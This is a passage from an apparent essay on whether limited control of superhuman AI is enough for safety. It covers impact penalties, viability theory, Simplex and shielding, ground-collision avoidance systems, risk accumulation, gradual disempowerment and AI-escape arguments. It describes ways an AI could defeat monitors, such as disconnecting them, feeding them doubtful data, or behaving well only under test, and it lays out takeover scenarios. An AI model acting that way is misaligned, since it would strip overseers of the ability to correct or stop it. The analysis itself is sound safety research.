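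Designers also have to choose *λ*. If it is too low, the agent causes side effects, and in these tests an agent with *λ* above 1 never reached its goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting *λ* while the system runs, with a guaranteed limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This suits an assistant that occasionally deletes a file someone has backed up. It is much less useful for preventing an act that must not happen even once, because a system with a very low long-run rate could still cause a disaster on its first day.

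### Who decides which irreversible acts matter

Almost every act changes something permanently. A restaurant destroys its ingredients, a builder covers a meadow and a teacher changes what a child knows. An AI that avoided all permanent changes would be useless, so someone has to decide which ones matter.

Relative reachability counts the states that an action puts out of reach, and that count depends on how the designers describe the world. Suppose a house contains the only copy of a will and a vase that a robot can put in any of nine places. The vase has ten possible states, nine whole and one broken, and the will has two, making 20 combinations. Breaking the vase puts 18 of them out of reach, while shredding the will puts only 10 out of reach. The penalty also shrinks with each breakage. In a room with a hundred vases, each breakage halves the number of reachable states, so the first adds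 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the eleventh less than 0.0005. The penalty therefore gives a robot that has broken ten vases almost no reason to spare the rest.

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states far more than others and suggest giving each state a weight, which an AI could learn from human feedback. That would help in the case of the will. But whoever gives the feedback would then decide the weights, and they may not be the people who bear the loss. People not yet born can't give feedback, though irreversible acts may affect them most. Random auxiliary goals have a similar problem, because they depend on which features of the world the designers included.

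Inaction can also have irreversible effects. A hospital AI that delays a treatment because the treatment is irreversible may let the patient die. In such a case, any rule that treats inaction as safe puts avoiding the treatment ahead of preventing the death.

Societies single out certain irreversible acts, such as demolishing a historic building, and name the people who must agree first. They rarely try to measure irreversibility in general. Operators could do the same for an AI by listing perhaps a dozen acts, including deleting the last backup and transferring ownership of the company, and requiring a named person's approval for each. This is a narrow form of sufficient control. A monitor could enforce it without computing which states can be reached from which others, but it would not address harms outside the list.

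### Acting before the boundary

If a forbidden outcome takes time to avert, a controller has to intervene while the system's state is still acceptable. Viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin set out in a 1991 book, describes exactly how early. Let *K* be the set of acceptable states. The viability kernel of *K* consists of the states from which at least one course of action keeps the system inside *K* forever. A state in *K* but outside the kernel is still acceptable, but, as *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) puts it in applying the theory, even the most severe control cannot keep the system within its limits.

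A vehicle approaching a wall is a simple case. At speed *v*, with a maximum braking rate of *b*, it needs a distance of *v*²/2*b* to stop. If it is moving at 10 metres per second and can slow by 5 metres per second each second, it needs 10 metres. A vehicle 8 metres from the wall at that speed hasn't touched anything yet, but it will hit the wall at about 4.5 metres per second even if the driver brakes fully.

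A driver who takes a second to react covers another 10 metres first, so the vehicle needs 20. With a delay of *t* seconds, the required distance is

*vt* + *v*²/2*b*

This assumes that the vehicle keeps a steady speed during the delay. If it is trying to hit the wall and speeds up by 5 metres per second in that second, it covers 12.5 metres and then needs another 22.5 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, so the safe distance becomes 35 metres. Against an opponent, the kernel must contain only states from which the controller can keep the system inside *K* whatever the opponent does. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) similarly defines a state as safe if the controller has a strategy that works against every possible behaviour of its environment.

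A human supervising a fast AI is like the driver with slow reactions. Suppose an AI can make 100 payments a second of up to £10 each, and a supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice a problem and freeze the account. The AI could spend up to £30,000 in that time. If the company can afford to lose at most £50,000, the supervisor has to start reacting by the time £20,000 has gone. If it can afford to lose only £20,000, the AI could exceed that limit before the supervisor froze the account, even if the supervisor started reacting at the first payment.

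The company can slow the AI down near the boundary. At one payment a second, only £300 can leave in 30 seconds. It can also have a device that reacts as fast as the AI acts, such as the payment gate, enforce the boundary. Either way, the supervisor's slowness reduces how much the AI may do but doesn't make the outcome uncontrollable. The supervisor still has to know where the boundary is and how fast the AI could reach it, and a superintelligence may find a faster way there.

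The controller doesn't need to work out the whole kernel. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), which applies the theory to ecosystems, notes that any smaller set of acceptable states in which a controller can stay forever lies inside the kernel. For the vehicle, the rule "never exceed 10 metres per second, and stay at least two seconds from the wall" defines one such set. At top speed the rule requires a distance of 20 metres, when a driver with instant reactions would need only 10, but anyone can apply it. Simple rules like this take away some freedom, and supervisors who don't understand a system well may have to give up a great deal of it.

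*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) applies the theory to AI agents. It proposes estimating, while an agent runs, how long it has before it leaves the permitted region, based on the current trend in a single score. If a score of 50 is rising by 10 an hour and the limit is 80, the estimate is three hours. The method assumes the trend is roughly linear over short periods. It would give plenty of warning of a slow drift out of bounds but none if an agent behaved perfectly until it took a single decisive step.

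### Simple controllers over complex ones

Engineers have long used simple devices to keep complex ones within bounds. Sha generalized the idea in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation Sha supervised, the paper describes an architecture called Simplex that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, aiming to combine the features of the first with the safety of the second.

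Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose a company has a slow sorting program that it has proved correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. It can use the fast one safely as follows:

1. A small verified program lets the fast sorter rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any.
2. A timer gives the fast sorter a fixed period to finish.
3. If it finishes in time, the verified program goes through the list once to check that the items are in order.
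4. If the list is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the items instead.

The result is correct whatever the fast sorter does. Sha points out that the sorter could be a human. The result would also be correct if the sorter were a superintelligence, as long as it could reach the list only through the verified program.

In steering a machine, a controller often can't determine whether a command is the right one, so Simplex checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the command and rejects the command if it couldn't. In Aubin's terms, the complex controller may issue any command that keeps the system within a part of the kernel that the simple controller can manage. The Boeing 777 uses this approach. Its normal flight software is sophisticated, while its secondary controller follows the rules that Boeing developed for the older 747. The normal software should keep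 the aircraft in states where the secondary controller could take over.

According to Sha, engineers have to verify three things: that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs in time, and that it works despite every fault in a stated list. The last condition is the hardest to meet for a superhuman AI, because nobody can list everything it might try.

Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or checks the agent's choice and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Unlike the penalties of Krakovna and Turner, the shield works even if all the agent's incentives favor the unsafe action. But it relies on an accurate model of the safety-relevant aspects of the environment.

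A shield can also account for an adversary. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests shields in small grid worlds, including one in which an opponent tries to catch the agent. The software computes the shield once, before training, by assuming that the opponent will make the moves that are worst for the agent. This is possible because the opponent can make only the moves in the model. A more capable opponent, like the disturber in Ashby's tables, might make a move that nobody had written down.

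The automatic ground-collision avoidance system in American fighter aircraft is perhaps the clearest success of a simple controller. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, a controller takes over and performs a single manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up. The controller doesn't need any information about where the pilot was going or why.

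The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) acts very late, and is meant to intervene within 1.5 seconds of the point of no return, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). In March 2021 it took over an F-22 that was diving towards the Pacific at about 800 miles per hour and an angle of 42 degrees. The aircraft was at 4,520 feet, less than six seconds from the water on that course, and it levelled out at 1,730 feet. Intervening earlier would have left a larger margin, but *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) explains that pilots often ignore or disable systems that interrupt normal flying. The designers therefore have to delay the intervention for as long as they safely can.

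The automatic ground collision avoidance system has a good record. Air Combat Command reports that tests up to 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. In April 2022, The Aviationist counted 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved, although the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, regards only one of the F-22 cases as definite. In one of the other two, the pilot responded to the system's warning and recovered before it took control.

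Two of the F-16 cases are directly relevant to slow supervisors because the automatic recovery device succeeded by not waiting for a human decision. In Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*, the Air Force says that both pilots came round during the recovery and helped with it, but that their own actions would have come too late.

The FAA VAIL Project says that F-16s have had no crash of this type in the more than eight years since the Air Force installed the system. This claim may depend on which aircraft and accidents one counts, since Popular Science mentions an Air Force display team pilot who died in 2018 after losing consciousness during training.

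### What superhuman AI lacks

All these systems have a good model of the danger. The ground-collision system relies on satellite positioning and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. Engineers also know how fast each type of aircraft can climb. Nobody has a comparable model of the ways a superhuman AI could cause harm, or knows how quickly it could do so.

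The fighter system also has no adversary, because the ground is passive and the pilot wants to survive. If we treat the 1,670 successful recoveries as independent trials, they suggest a failure rate below about 0.2 per cent in similar conditions. An adversary would look for different conditions, and we can learn little from the record about how often it would find them.

Some of the system's best features would be weaknesses against an opponent. LeClair and colleagues say that pilots must be able to disconnect it at once, in case it activates by mistake. An AI that could disconnect its own monitor would effectively be unmonitored. The system also switches itself off when its sensor data may be unreliable, because a mistaken dive would be worse than no help. An AI could disable a monitor designed this way just by feeding it doubtful data.

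A monitor for a superhuman AI should block an act whenever its safety is uncertain. That is reasonable for a payment, which can usually wait for a check, but it would be dangerous in an aircraft or a power grid, where stopping is itself a hazard. The engineering record is most encouraging for boundaries such as a payment gate, where the designers know exactly what they want to prevent, a refusal does little harm, and the AI's other behavior doesn't need to be restricted as long as it cannot bypass the gate.

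## Whether limited control is enough for safety

A superhuman AI may still be unsafe even if its operator has a working payment gate, a working off switch and a monitor that blocks a dozen irreversible acts. Yampolskiy accepts that some kinds of control may be possible in some situations, but thinks partial control is probably insufficient in most cases. For existential impacts, he writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety".

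Control can be partial in scope or in reliability, and Yampolskiy's reasons for the remark mainly concern reliability. He argues that people can at best hope for safer AI, never for AI that is 100 per cent safe, and that this is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. But people still have good reason to prefer a 1 per cent risk of extinction to a 50 per cent one. Yampolskiy seems to agree. Von Wendt and Ellen's summary of his paper on the online forum LessWrong, which is largely in his own words, concludes that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts. Whether limited control is enough therefore depends on how low the risk has to be.

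He says less about scope, except to claim that every kind of control between literal obedience and complete delegation trades safety against control. A commenter on the summary objects that he examines two extremes but doesn't support the view that nothing in between can work. Other writers have argued in more detail about what a short list of target outcomes leaves out.

### How small risks accumulate

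After an irrecoverable failure, nobody can repair the arrangement and try again. With the bank vault's daily risk of 0.1 per cent, independent from day to day, the chance of ten years without such a failure is only about 2.6 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance of lasting ten years, the daily risk *p* has to satisfy

(1 − *p*)³⁶⁵⁰ ≥ 0.99

which means that *p* must be below about 3 in a million. That is more than 300 times smaller than 0.1 per cent.

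The operators could not establish such a low failure rate just by running the system. To be 95 per cent confident of it, they would need about 1.1 million days (3,000 years) without a failure. They could run a thousand copies for three years instead, but the copies would share the same flaws, and an AI that behaves well during a test may behave differently later. The operators would need other evidence, such as a proof that the barrier has no gap of a certain kind.

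Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the arrangement is equally likely to be perfectly sound or to have a hidden flaw that gives it a 0.2 per cent risk of failing each day. The risk on the first day is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of lasting ten years is slightly above 50 per cent, because a sound arrangement stays sound. If the opponent becomes more capable over time, the chance of lasting falls instead. With a daily risk that starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles every year, the chance of lasting even three years is less than 8 per cent.

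The result also changes a great deal if most failures are recoverable. Suppose something goes wrong on 0.1 per cent of days, but only one failure in a thousand is irrecoverable. The operators should expect three or four failures in ten years, with about a 99.6 per cent chance that none is irrecoverable. They can also learn from each one. A cap on resources can therefore improve safety by keeping failures small enough to repair, even if it doesn't prevent any.

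An AI that rewrites itself may run a risk with each new version rather than each day. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky says that proving such an AI cannot keep its goals stable would require ruling out a low total chance of failure over many rounds of self-modification. Showing that every round carries some risk is not enough. If the first round has a 0.5 per cent chance of failure and each later round has half the chance of the one before, the total stays below 1 per cent however many rounds there are. Whether a real AI could improve its checks that quickly is unknown.

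### Harms missing from the list

Even perfectly reliable control over a list of known harms would not help with a harm that nobody had listed. For example, an AI might only give advice and have no access to money or machinery. If it talks to ten million people a day and persuades one in a thousand of them to make a choice they would otherwise have rejected, it changes 10,000 decisions a day, even though each conversation may look harmless on its own.

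Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose their influence over society without any AI seeking power. They say economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. Companies serve customers who earn wages, and governments need citizens who work and pay taxes. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, people would lose much of their influence.

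Workers' pay in the United States has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for more than a century. If all income were taxed at the same rate, workers would supply about 60 per cent of the revenue. If their share of GDP fell to 5 per cent, so would their share of the revenue, and the government would have much less to fear from a general strike.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, because companies that keep people in charge would lose business to those that don't. A government might try to protect human jobs, but companies that had grown rich on AI could spend money to influence policy and public opinion. The loss might be hard to see at first, since the economy would be growing and many people could be better off. In the more extreme version, AI systems later outcompete people for land and energy until even necessities become unaffordable.

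None of this requires an AI to get past its off switch or exceed a limit. Full control over each AI would not prevent it either, because a company that determined everything its systems did could still choose to replace its staff. Kulveit and colleagues say themselves that it is not sufficient to make individual AI systems do what their designers intend. Their argument therefore counts against any safety plan that deals with one system at a time, however much control it aims for. Most research on AI safety has concentrated on individual systems, according to Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.)

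Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. People also act on what they expect. Customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, causing the failure. Workers who expect to lose their influence may likewise strike, organise or elect a government that restricts AI, long before the loss is complete. Jedlička thinks a society would be unlikely to slide towards catastrophe without serious conflict. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but doubt it would succeed, because pressure on one part of society weakens the defences of the others.

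Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the decline is inevitable. But the resistance he expects would come from voters, workers and governments, and a company can't build that into a system. Operators could add "people keep their influence over society" to the target outcomes, but that outcome is very broad, and people may lose their influence without any single act that a monitor could block.

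### Machinery that evolves

Remmelt Ellen, who co-wrote the summary of Yampolskiy's paper, and his mentor, the philosopher Forrest Landry, make a stronger claim. They argue that if machinery could maintain and reproduce itself without people, it would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and nobody could prevent this, including the machinery itself. They call the theory substrate needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material of which a system consists. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the argument in nine steps, roughly as follows:

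1. No system can fully sense, model or steer its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself therefore has effects that even a superintelligence cannot foresee.
3. Some of its new parts will promote growth more than the AI intended.
4. Natural selection favours such parts because they last longer or leave more copies.
5. Holding the AI to its original goals against this pressure takes more control than any system can have.
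6. Over time, parts that serve their own needs replace those that don't.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible conditions. Chip-making, for instance, uses temperatures and chemicals that would kill people.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. In the long run the machines destroy all biological life, whatever values the AI had at the start.

The post compares the new parts with cancer cells. The immune system suppresses most of them, but a few escape and kill the host.

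In the discussion under the post, people on both sides call step 5 the crux. Critics on LessWrong reply that small errors need not build up, since engineers already use inspections and backups to cancel them, and a superintelligence should be better at this than people. One critic suspects the result holds only over infinite time. Another points out that societies can resist a profitable temptation for many generations, as the Hindu majority in India has by not eating cows.

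Defenders answer that backups work well in aircraft because the software seldom changes, whereas this machinery would constantly learn and rebuild itself. They also think the comparison with India fails because people and cows need much the same environment. People have a reason to look after the living world, since they would die without it, but self-sufficient machines would not have that reason.

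A simple calculation shows what step 5 has to establish. Suppose that in each cycle of production, parts that tend to spread make 10 per cent more copies than the others, and inspectors then remove a fraction *c* of them. Each cycle multiplies their number, relative to the other parts, by 1.1 × (1 − *c*), so they die out despite this advantage if *c* is above about 9 per cent. But if the inspectors can't recognise some type of part, *c* is zero for that type, and a type that starts as one part in a million makes up half of all parts after about 145 cycles. Ellen and Landry therefore need to show that such a type will always appear and that nobody will recognise it in time. This is hard to show, because a fault usually becomes easier to notice as it spreads.

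*Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, a proposal for a project that Ellen leads, acknowledges that nobody has yet proved the claim in mathematical notation from sound premises. ("Hashiness" refers to hash functions, which scramble data so that a tiny change in the input has unpredictable effects.) The theory does identify a real problem, that good values at the start may not last, but step 5 depends on the much stronger claim that they cannot last.

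*Substrate Needs Convergence*, a short introduction to the theory, also applies it only to machines that form a fully self-sufficient ecosystem, and concludes that the only safe course is not to build them. Limited control still has a use in the meantime. People could make "no machinery reproduces itself without human help" a target outcome and enforce it for as long as AI depends on their factories and power stations, though the rule would bind only those who adopted it.

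### Systems that other people build

Yampolskiy quotes a purported theorem that "the global control problem has no solution". The global problem is to keep every advanced AI in the world under control, the reasoning being that a single exception might cause a catastrophe. The theorem comes with two short proofs. In one, a developer has proved that an AI program is safe, but someone extracts the program, removes its safety features and distributes the altered version so widely that nobody can recall it. In the other, someone independently discovers an equally capable program without safety features and distributes that.

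Both stories could happen, and they show that a safe program is not enough to make the world safe, but they do not prove that either outcome will occur. In each, somebody has to obtain a dangerous program and spread it before anyone intervenes. People can try to prevent both acts, for instance by guarding the program's files or restricting sales of the chips needed to run it.

Even if every developer is careful, the risk that at least one loses control of its AI may be too high when there are many developers. If 50 developers each have a 99 per cent chance of keeping their own AI within bounds for ten years, and their chances are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is about 61 per cent. With 100 developers it is about 37 per cent. Yampolskiy studies a single AI for simplicity, reasoning that if people can't control one, they can't control many. But controlling one AI would not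 show that people can control many.

Whether limited control is enough for safety depends on what a single failure can do. If one uncontrolled AI could overpower everyone else, the world's safety would depend on its most careless developer. If other AI systems under human control could contain it, humanity could survive several failures. There is little evidence about which case is more realistic, and the answer may depend on how much more capable the uncontrolled AI is than the others.

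The people who control an AI may also be a danger, since, as Yampolskiy points out, they can give it malevolent orders. An off switch doesn't protect others if only the person who ordered an attack can press it. Full control would make this worse, because an owner who could determine everything the AI did could use it for any purpose. To protect others, someone else needs a veto that the owner cannot remove.

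### What limits cost

Developers who compete with one another have a reason to loosen any limit that makes their AI less useful. At one extreme is a program that can only play noughts and crosses, which Yampolskiy calls fully controllable because people can verify its code. At the other is an AI with free access to bank accounts, laboratories and computer networks, which could do a great deal of good or harm.

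Between these extremes, how much a limit reduces an AI's usefulness depends on how the limit works. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 useful changes to a factory every day, and the company has ten engineers who can each review 20 a day. If every change needs approval, the company can make at most 200 changes a day, a fifth of those proposed. But if a simple program can show that 900 of the changes don't affect anything dangerous, the engineers have to review only the other 100, and the company can still make all 1,000 if they approve them.

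In this example, a rival that accepts every change gets five times as many changes as a company that reviews them all, but no more than a company that sorts them first. The pressure to remove limits is therefore strongest where nobody has found an easy way to tell dangerous acts from harmless ones. People may also need the limits most in those areas.

Limits also can't ensure that an AI does good work, because good work is a liveness property, which no monitor can enforce. Poor work becomes a safety problem when people rely on an AI to prevent a disaster. For example, if an AI runs a country's defences against epidemics, forbidding certain actions won't make it stop an outbreak.

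### Limited control for a limited time

Given that complete control is impossible, Haider wants developers to put their money, time and computing power into managing risk. They would test systems for harmful behaviour before it escalates, monitor them while they run and have people ready to intervene. This is sensible for failures that people can notice and repair, which may be the great majority, but it helps much less against those they can't recover from.

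Bostrom regards capability control as a temporary and auxiliary measure. Yampolskiy says the general view is that such methods are not a long-term solution, and cites Bostrom in support. He adds that motivation selection probably has to be designed into an AI before people start using it. If that is right, developers can't rely on external limits now and hope to improve a finished system's motives later. But they can use those limits to protect themselves while they design and test a better system.

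Extra time could be valuable. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances of solving the problem, given 200 years to work on it and no penalty for failure. Limited control offers a little more time and a smaller penalty for some failures. A daily risk of 3 in a million adds up to about 0.1 per cent over a year of protection. That risk might be worth taking for a year of safety research, but not if developers spend the year making AI more capable and learn nothing about how to make it safe.

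Safeguards can also lead people to take more risks. If a new safeguard cuts the risk from each system to a tenth, and a company then runs twenty times as many systems, the total risk doubles. Whether a temporary measure helps therefore depends on how people respond to it.

### What different goals require

Some safety goals need only a barrier or a switch, while others need good judgement from the AI or cooperation between governments.

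| Goal | What it requires | Whether limited control is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing a named act | A barrier or monitor that covers every way of doing it | Yes, if no route is missing |
| Stopping on command | A switch that the AI can't get past, or an AI that won't interfere with it | Yes, while the AI runs only on machines its operators control |
| Giving reliable advice | Competence and honesty, or a way to check the answers | Only for advice that someone can check or try out safely |
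| Acting well unsupervised | Good judgement in situations nobody foresaw | No |
| Keeping humans safe indefinitely | Acceptable behaviour from every powerful AI, and institutions that go on serving people | No |

People can sometimes test advice that they can't check by reasoning. If an AI recommends new timings for a city's traffic lights, the city can try them at one junction for a week without understanding why the AI chose them, and go back to the old ones if they don't work. Such a trial isn't possible for advice on whether to start a war, or for a medicine whose side effects take twenty years to appear. In those cases people have to trust the adviser or do without the advice.

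Acting well unsupervised is a different kind of goal because it requires the AI to use its own judgement. Haider gives the example of a self-driving car that can either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and perhaps hurt its passengers. Moral theories disagree about what the car should do, and philosophers such as John McDowell think such decisions take practical wisdom, which cannot be reduced to rules. If they are right, no list of forbidden acts will be enough. Full control would not help either, because if someone else determined everything the AI did, it would not be acting unsupervised. The designers need motivation selection that works in situations they never considered. The operators can make this easier by using the car only on motorways, where pedestrians are rare.

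Keeping humans safe indefinitely is the hardest of these goals. It is harder even than meeting Rudnick's condition that a limit last as long as the superintelligence does, because it covers every AI anyone ever builds and harms nobody has thought of yet. Even full control over one AI would not achieve it. But people have never had an indefinite guarantee against nuclear war either, and they still have good reason to reduce the risk. A more modest goal is a 99 per cent chance of avoiding an irrecoverable failure over the next ten years. At that rate, the chance of avoiding one for a century would be only about 90 per cent, so people would have to use each decade to make the next one safer.
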